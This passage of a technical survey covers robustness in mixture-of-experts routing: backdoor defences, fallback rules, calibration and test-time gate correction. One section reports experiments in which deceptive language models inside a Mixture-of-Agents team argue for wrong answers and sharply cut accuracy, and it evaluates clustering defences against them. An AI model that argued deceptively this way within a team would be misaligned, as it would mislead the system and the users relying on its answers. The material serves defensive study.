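The method also helped when attackers changed the connections between nodes. With 10% of the connections altered, accuracy on the same network was 39.94%, compared with 34.52% for an undefended model and 37.64% for SoftMedian. Replacing the retrained router with random choices made backdoor attacks succeed much more often on small datasets and somewhat more often on large ones, so the router did contribute to the defense. With 12 experts, one attack succeeded over 25% of the time on three datasets, and with 48 experts it almost never succeeded. But the number of experts running at once also rose from two to eight, so extra compute may have contributed to that improvement.

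### One deceptive model in a team

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tests the effect of deceptive models in Mixture-of-Agents, the system that combines drafts over several rounds. In the version tested, three models write drafts, three more revise them, and a final model writes the answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the final model of a team. When one of the revising models argued for wrong conclusions, the team's win rate fell to 37.9%.

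Another test used difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages. The final model had no access to the passage and had to rely on the other models' arguments. Honest models had the correct answer, while deceptive models argued against it and for a wrong one. The table gives accuracy for three sizes of final model.

| Deceptive models, of six | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
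| 1 | 71.8% | 87.8% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 43.0% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 8.2% | 8.4% |

A larger final model resisted a single deceptive model better here, but its size made little difference on AlpacaEval. The position of the deceptive models also mattered. With the 70B model, accuracy was 23.2% when all three deceptive models wrote first drafts and 64.2% when they revised honest ones, because the honest drafts made their deception less effective.

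The worst case came when each model saw only part of the passage. With Mixtral as the final model, one deceptive reviser lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. The other two revisers were honest, so a majority vote would have been right whenever both supported the correct answer. Answer fusion doesn't limit a member's influence to a fixed weight, so one persuasive argument can outweigh two honest ones. A corrupted member can also do more harm than a missing one, since removing the deceptive model and its part of the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 45 points, depending on the final model and the type of deception.

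#### Filtering the drafts

Wolf and colleagues tried several defences against a single deceptive reviser. The table gives accuracy in the worst case above.

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Keep all the drafts, but tell the final model which cluster each is in | 55% |
| Answer from every subset of the drafts, then vote | 61% |
| Answer from every subset, then discard the smaller cluster of answers | 80% |
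| Discard the smaller cluster of drafts | 82% |

Voting over subsets recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy, perhaps because each of the three drafts appears in four of the seven possible subsets, so most votes came from subsets that included the deceptive draft. Discarding the smaller cluster of drafts was the most accurate method and ran the final model only once. On AlpacaEval, both methods that discard a cluster restored the full win rate.

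Clustering, like a median, depends on an honest majority. If two of the three revisers were deceptive and gave similar arguments, the filter would probably discard the honest one. It could also discard an honest model that was the only one that had read the relevant part of the passage. The experiment didn't test that risk, because every honest model already had the answer.

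## Ways to limit the damage from routing errors

No known defence makes a router perfect, so developers also try to reduce the harm from its mistakes. They can train experts to handle inputs meant for other experts, run extra experts when the router's scores are close, correct the gate weights while the model answers, or send uncertain cases to a general model or a person. Replaying recorded routes helps in reinforcement learning by keeping two programs consistent, but it doesn't improve a poor route.

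### Experts that cope with the wrong inputs

In ordinary training, an expert learns only from the tokens that reach it, so it may handle other tokens badly. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) changed the training loss, but not the routing rule, to reduce this weakness. At each step, their method divides the loss among the experts. It multiplies the loss of each token that expert $i$ processed by the expert's gate weight and by the length of the expert's output vector. The sum of these products, divided by the number of tokens in the batch, is the expert's attributed loss $\ell_i$. A running average over many steps, $\hat\ell_i$, smooths out the noise.

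Each layer also keeps a weight $\mu_i$ for every expert and updates it by

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \frac{e^{\mu_i + \eta\hat\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j + \eta\hat\ell_j}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the shift. The training loss is $\sum_i \mu_i \ell_i$, added up over the layers. An expert with a high attributed loss gets more weight, which strengthens the learning signal from the tokens it handles. No extra experts run, and training was no slower. But the division is by all tokens in the batch, so a busy expert can have a high attributed loss without being a weak one.

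In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, the average score on seven tests rose from 66.25% to 67.67%. Two-thirds of this gain came from ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande. Each has fewer than 1,300 questions, so chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points. Teng and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. In a 746-million-parameter model, all four values of $\eta$ that they tried beat ordinary training, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The gain is therefore probably real but small, and its exact size is uncertain.

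They also tested routing mistakes directly, by replacing each token's top-ranked experts with experts from the middle of the ranking.

| Training | Loss, normal routing | Loss, middle-ranked experts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.187 | 7.249 | 4.062 |
| Distributionally robust | 3.182 | 7.071 | 3.889 |

The increase in loss from misrouting is 4.3% smaller with the new method, but the loss still more than doubles. Misrouting divides the correct token's probability by about 58 in the ordinary model and by about 49 in the model with the new method, so neither would be usable with routing this bad.

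It is also unclear how much the shifting weights contribute. With the $\eta$ of 0.01 or 0.001 used in the main runs, the update formula gives an expert whose smoothed loss is higher by 1 a weight only about 1% or 0.1% larger. In one of the paper's comparison runs, the running average never changes, so the weights stay equal. That run averaged 0.6139 on five tests, compared with 0.6096 for ordinary training and 0.6263 for the default version. A version with a faster running average scored 0.6152, barely more than with equal weights. Repeated runs would be needed to separate these effects from chance.

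The best version's gain on those five tests fell from 1.7 points with six routed experts per token to 0.6 with twelve. That fits the tie formula, since one wrong expert usually has a smaller gate weight when each token uses more experts.

#### Early exposure to misrouted inputs

An older way to limit the damage from routing errors is to train each expert on other experts' inputs at first. Bicici, Keskin and Akarun (2018), in *Conditional Information Gain Networks*, arranged small image networks in a tree, with a router at each fork. During training, an image takes every branch whose probability is at least a threshold $\rho$, which starts at zero and rises later. Each expert therefore trains on all kinds of images first, then mostly on the kinds routed to it. After training, an image takes only the most probable branch at each fork.

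On handwritten digits, every image took every branch for the first 25 of 100 passes through the data. After that, only about 2% of images took both branches at a fork because the routing was uncertain. The system reached 99.36% accuracy, compared with 99.25% for a conventional network with ten times as many parameters. The digit results don't include a version without the initial period of using every branch, so they don't measure how much it helped.

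#### Shared experts

A shared expert processes every token, so the router can't leave it out. With shared experts $f_{S,l}$ and routed experts $f_i$, the layer's output is

$$\sum_l f_{S,l}(x) + \sum_i g_i(x)\,f_i(x).$$

He and colleagues argue that shared experts learn the structure common to all inputs, so the routed experts need to learn only local differences. Suppose the correct output is 10, of which 8 is common to all inputs and 2 is local, and the router picks a wrong expert whose local part is −1. If that expert has learned only half of the common part, it outputs 4 − 1 = 3, an error of 7. If a shared expert supplies the full 8, the total is 7 and the error is only 3. The shared expert would make no difference if the wrong expert had learned the whole common part, because the output would be 7 either way.

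Shared experts therefore protect against gaps in what the routed experts have learned, but not against a wrong contribution from the routed experts. The models that Teng and colleagues misrouted had two shared experts, and their loss still more than doubled. A shared expert can also become a single point of failure, as in the earlier DeepSeekMoE test.

### More experts when the router is unsure

Top-k selection uses the same number of experts for an obvious choice and a near tie. An alternative is to add experts in order of weight until their total reaches a threshold $\tau$:

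$$k(x) = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_{(i)}(x) \ge \tau\Big\},$$

where $g_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest softmax weight. With the weights 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078 from the three-expert example and a threshold of 0.9, the system runs two experts. If the scores were ten times as large, the first weight would be 0.993 and one expert would be enough.

*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to adapters, choosing $\tau$ on a small unlabelled sample so that the average number of experts matches a set budget. It also proves that leaving out the remaining experts changes the output by at most $(1-\tau)$ times the length of the longest expert output. The proof keeps the original softmax weights, but the method rescales them to sum to one, which can double the bound. In the example, the two selected experts have a total weight of 0.922, so the doubled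 bound is $2 \times 0.078 \times 10 = 1.56$. The actual change is 1.06, from 6.67 to 7.73.

The bound measures closeness to the dense blend, not to the correct answer. If the router gives a weight of 0.99 to an unsuitable expert, the rule runs that expert alone. Saliencro and colleagues add up to two more experts when the outputs of the selected ones disagree, but this check needs at least two outputs to compare, so it misses the router's most confident mistakes.

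The reported accuracy gains are not reliable evidence for the rule. In the main table, DoRA beats LoRA, another standard method, by exactly 0.6 points on all eight tests with both base models. Separate measurements would almost never produce such a uniform gap.

Other systems use different signals to decide how many experts to run. *Meta-Attention* (2026) runs one of three experts when its uncertainty estimate is below a threshold and blends all three otherwise. *GeMoE* (2026) sets the number by the entropy of the gate weights, which is higher when the weights are more even. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert its own cutoff, based on a running average over past tokens, and sends a token to every expert whose cutoff it passes. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, this lowered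 the loss by 0.067 compared with using a fixed number of experts, equivalent to training on 1.6 times as much text. The method also changes how the experts learn and balances their work without an extra loss term, so the gain can't be attributed to hedging alone.

A simple version of the same idea is to add the next expert whenever the margin is small. That would prevent many flips, but in Gu's tests on OLMoE, the margin predicted which flips were harmful no better than chance. Much of the extra computation would go to ties between interchangeable experts.

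### Sampling the uncertain choices

Chen and colleagues found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router's softmax weight, averaged over tokens and layers, falls by more than 3.9 percentage points from the first-ranked expert to the fifth, but by less than 1.5 points from the fifth to the thirty-second. Halving the number of active experts barely changed accuracy when the model always picked its most likely next token, but it made the model less likely to get at least one answer right when it wrote many varied answers to each question.

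One method keeps the five highest-scoring experts and draws three more at random from those ranked 6 to 32, favouring higher scores. The selected experts keep their original weights, rescaled to sum to one. Each answer then follows a slightly different route, so a poor choice among the lower-ranked experts doesn't necessarily affect every answer.

Randomizing the routes did little harm on problems the model could already solve. On 79 such competition problems, Qwen3's success rate fell by 0.1 points, compared with 2.6 points when the researchers instead made its choice of words more random. Of 13 problems that the model had failed in all 32 ordinary attempts, it solved four with random routes and one with more random word choice.

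A system can use this variety only by generating several answers and picking one. Over four models and five tests, random routes added an average of 4.3 points when a verifier picked the best of 32 answers and 3.2 points when the verifier weighted a vote among them. Generating each answer took within 1% of the usual time, but 32 answers require 32 times the generation, plus the verifier. The method therefore adds little computation to a system that already samples many answers, but a lot to one that writes a single answer.

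### Correcting the gate weights at test time

Expert Preference Optimization retrains a router once for all inputs. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *C3PO*, instead adjust the gate weights separately for each question. C3PO finds the three most similar questions in a reference set that the model answered correctly. It then looks for weights $\omega$ that lower the average loss on those three,

$$L(\omega) = \frac{\sum_i K(x_i, x)\,\ell(f(x_i, \omega), y_i)}{\sum_i K(x_i, x)},$$

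where $x$ is the new question, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a reference question and its answer, and $K$ is larger for more similar questions. After ten steps of gradient descent, the model answers the new question with the adjusted weights. The method changes only the last token's weights in the last five layers, for the 20 highest-scoring experts in each.

Average accuracy on six tests rose from 69.9% to 79.2% for OLMoE and from 66.4% to 74.4% for DeepSeekMoE. The paper describes this as about 93% of the oracle's performance, but the unmodified OLMoE already reached 82%. The method closed 61% of the gap to the oracle for OLMoE and 56% for DeepSeekMoE.

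C3PO depends on its reference data. The original sets had 2,000 to 8,000 questions each, on subjects related to the tests. Su, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, tried a reduced version of C3PO with 100 reference questions per test. Average accuracy fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.9 for Qwen1.5-MoE, and rose by 0.8 for OLMoE. The tests differed too, so the smaller reference sets may not be the only reason.

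Su and colleagues' own method needs no reference data. It adds a correction to each router's scores and adjusts these corrections so that the model better predicts the text it already has. It does this first with the prompt, then every 128 tokens with the prompt and the answer so far. If that answer contains a mistake, the corrections are fitted to the mistake too.

Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Routing by Analogy*, do the expensive work in advance. For every token in a set of solved questions, their method takes one gradient step on the router scores to make the correct token more likely, and stores the new scores with the vector that the router received. In use, each router looks up the closest stored vector and mixes the stored scores $r_{\text{mem}}$ with its own:

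$$r_{\text{final}} = (1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda\,r_{\text{mem}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures similarity. If nothing in memory resembles the current vector, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the original router decides.

| Method | Reference data | Average gain, in points | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO | Thousands of related solved questions | 8.0–9.3 | About 5 times the normal computation in total |
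| Su and colleagues | None | 1.9–2.7 | 4.2 times the normal computation in total |
| Lyu and colleagues | Solved questions from the same benchmarks | 0.6–0.7 | A memory search at every router |

The gains were measured on different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. It is more useful to compare each method with a simpler use of the same resources. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on Lyu and colleagues' reference questions raised its accuracy by 3.5 points, while their method raised it by 0.7, although the two were about equal on GPT-OSS-20B. On the three tests where Su and colleagues could take a majority vote, DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 51.1% when voting over three ordinary answers and 50.3% with a single rerouted answer. On a coding test where they measured computation and time, generating three answers required 14% less computation than generating one rerouted answer, but took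 34 seconds instead of 20. Combining rerouting with voting averaged 53.0% on the three voting tests, so better routes can add to the benefit of voting.

### When reported confidence is reliable

Deciding when to hedge requires calibrated confidence. A calibrated system is right on 70% of the inputs for which it reports 70% confidence. Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) asked whether calibrating each expert is enough to calibrate the whole system in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*.

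Under hard selection, calibrating each expert separately keeps the whole system calibrated if only the share of inputs going to each expert changes. For example, if two experts are each right on 70% of the inputs for which they report 70% confidence, the system is also right on 70% of such inputs, however they are divided between the experts. The system may lose calibration if an expert starts to receive different kinds of input, because newly misrouted inputs may be harder than those on which the developer calibrated that expert.

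Soft selection can become miscalibrated even when the experts stay calibrated, because different combinations of weights and outputs can give the same blended confidence. Suppose a soft system reports 70% confidence for two groups of inputs and is right on 80% of the first and 60% of the second. If the groups are equally common, the system is calibrated. If the second group grows to 90% of inputs, accuracy falls to 62% but the reported confidence stays at 70%. Wong and colleagues prove that the system stays calibrated under every such change in the mix only if it is calibrated separately for each combination of weights and outputs.

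The soft systems tested had four experts. The table covers images whose labels people disagreed about and online comments that mention demographic groups. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Robust training gives more weight to high-loss examples.

| Model | Accuracy, images | Calibration error, images | Accuracy, comments | Calibration error, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
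| Single classifier | 64.8% | 0.276 | 86.7% | 0.105 |
| Soft mixture | 63.7% | 0.281 | 86.6% | 0.108 |
| Soft mixture, each expert calibrated | 63.7% | 0.262 | 86.6% | 0.101 |
| Soft mixture, robust training | 61.2% | 0.074 | 86.8% | 0.037 |

Calibrating the experts separately helped little, which is consistent with the theory. But the single classifier, which has no router, was almost as badly calibrated as the soft mixture, so most of the error in these tests must come from ordinary overconfidence, not blending. Wong and colleagues didn't test a hard-routed model, so only the proof supports the advantage of hard selection. On the full image set, robust training lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and raised the calibration error from 0.055 to 0.090.

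Developers can look for other warning signs. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (2024) found that changes in the gate weights can help reveal when inputs no longer resemble the training data, and it combines the experts differently when that happens. In *Calibrated Knowledge Aggregation in Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts for Continual VQA*, a system that answers questions about images assigns higher confidence to its answers when its experts agree, which works only if the experts don't share the same mistakes.

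### Falling back to a general model or a person

In the earlier query-routing example, specialists are 90% accurate on correctly routed queries and 50% accurate on misrouted ones. A general model that is 86% accurate should therefore answer any query for which the router is less than 90% likely to have picked the right specialist.

A router that isn't accurate enough to use on every query can still be useful if uncertain queries go to the general model instead. Suppose the router is right 98% of the time on 60% of queries and 65% of the time on the rest, or 84.8% overall. Following it on every query gives a final accuracy of 83.9%, which is worse than using the general model alone. Using the general model for the uncertain 40% raises this to 87.9%, but the router has to recognise which queries are uncertain. A cascade doesn't have to do this because it checks the finished answer, but it then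 depends on how reliable the check is.

When a person reviews the answer, the rule has to include the cost of their time. If a wrong answer costs \$200, a review costs \$5 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, a review has an expected cost of $5 + 0.05 \times 200 = \$15$, so it is worthwhile when the system's chance of error is above 7.5%.

Either rule can fail when the model is overconfident. On the images that people found most ambiguous, the ordinary soft mixture that Wong and colleagues tested had an average confidence near 0.9 but an accuracy of roughly 0.6. A system that sent images to a person only when its confidence was below 0.85 would probably fail to send many of its worst cases. Developers therefore have to base the cutoff on error rates measured on difficult inputs, including ones that fit no expert.

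### When a second expert is worth its cost

The earlier two-expert formula leads to a rule for adding an expert. Suppose the experts' outputs differ by $D$, and the second is exactly right with probability $p$ while the first is right otherwise. Compared with running only the first, adding the second with weight $w$ reduces the expected squared error by

$$D^2\,w\,(2p - w).$$

As before, the best weight matches the probability, and at $w = p$ the reduction is $D^2p^2$. If $w$ is more than twice $p$, adding the second expert makes the result worse. Let $c$ be the cost of running the second expert and $v$ the value of reducing the squared error by 1. With the best weight, the second expert is worth running when

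$$p > \frac{1}{D}\sqrt{\frac{c}{v}}.$$

| Chance that the second expert is right | Reduction, $D = 10$, best weight | Reduction, $D = 10$, weight fixed at 0.3 | Reduction, $D = 2$, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | −6 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 4 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 16 | 15 | 0.64 |

Suppose the second expert is worth running only if it reduces the expected squared error by more than one unit. At $D = 10$, its chance of being right must then be above 10%. At $D = 2$, the chance must be above 50%, and in that case the router should have ranked it first. Experts that can replace each other are therefore rarely worth running together for this purpose. The system can't know $D$ for a new input before running both experts, so a developer has to estimate it from a sample of past inputs on which both ran.

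When whole answers are scored as right or wrong, a second model helps only if something can choose between the answers. Suppose the second model is right on 10% of queries where the first is wrong, and wrong on 15% of queries where the first is right. If a check switches to the second answer in 70% of the cases where that corrects an error and 10% of the cases where it introduces one, accuracy rises by $7 - 1.5 = 5.5$ points. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, the second model and the check are worth using when their combined cost is less than 2.75 cents per query. If the check picked between the answers at random, accuracy would fall by 2.5 points.
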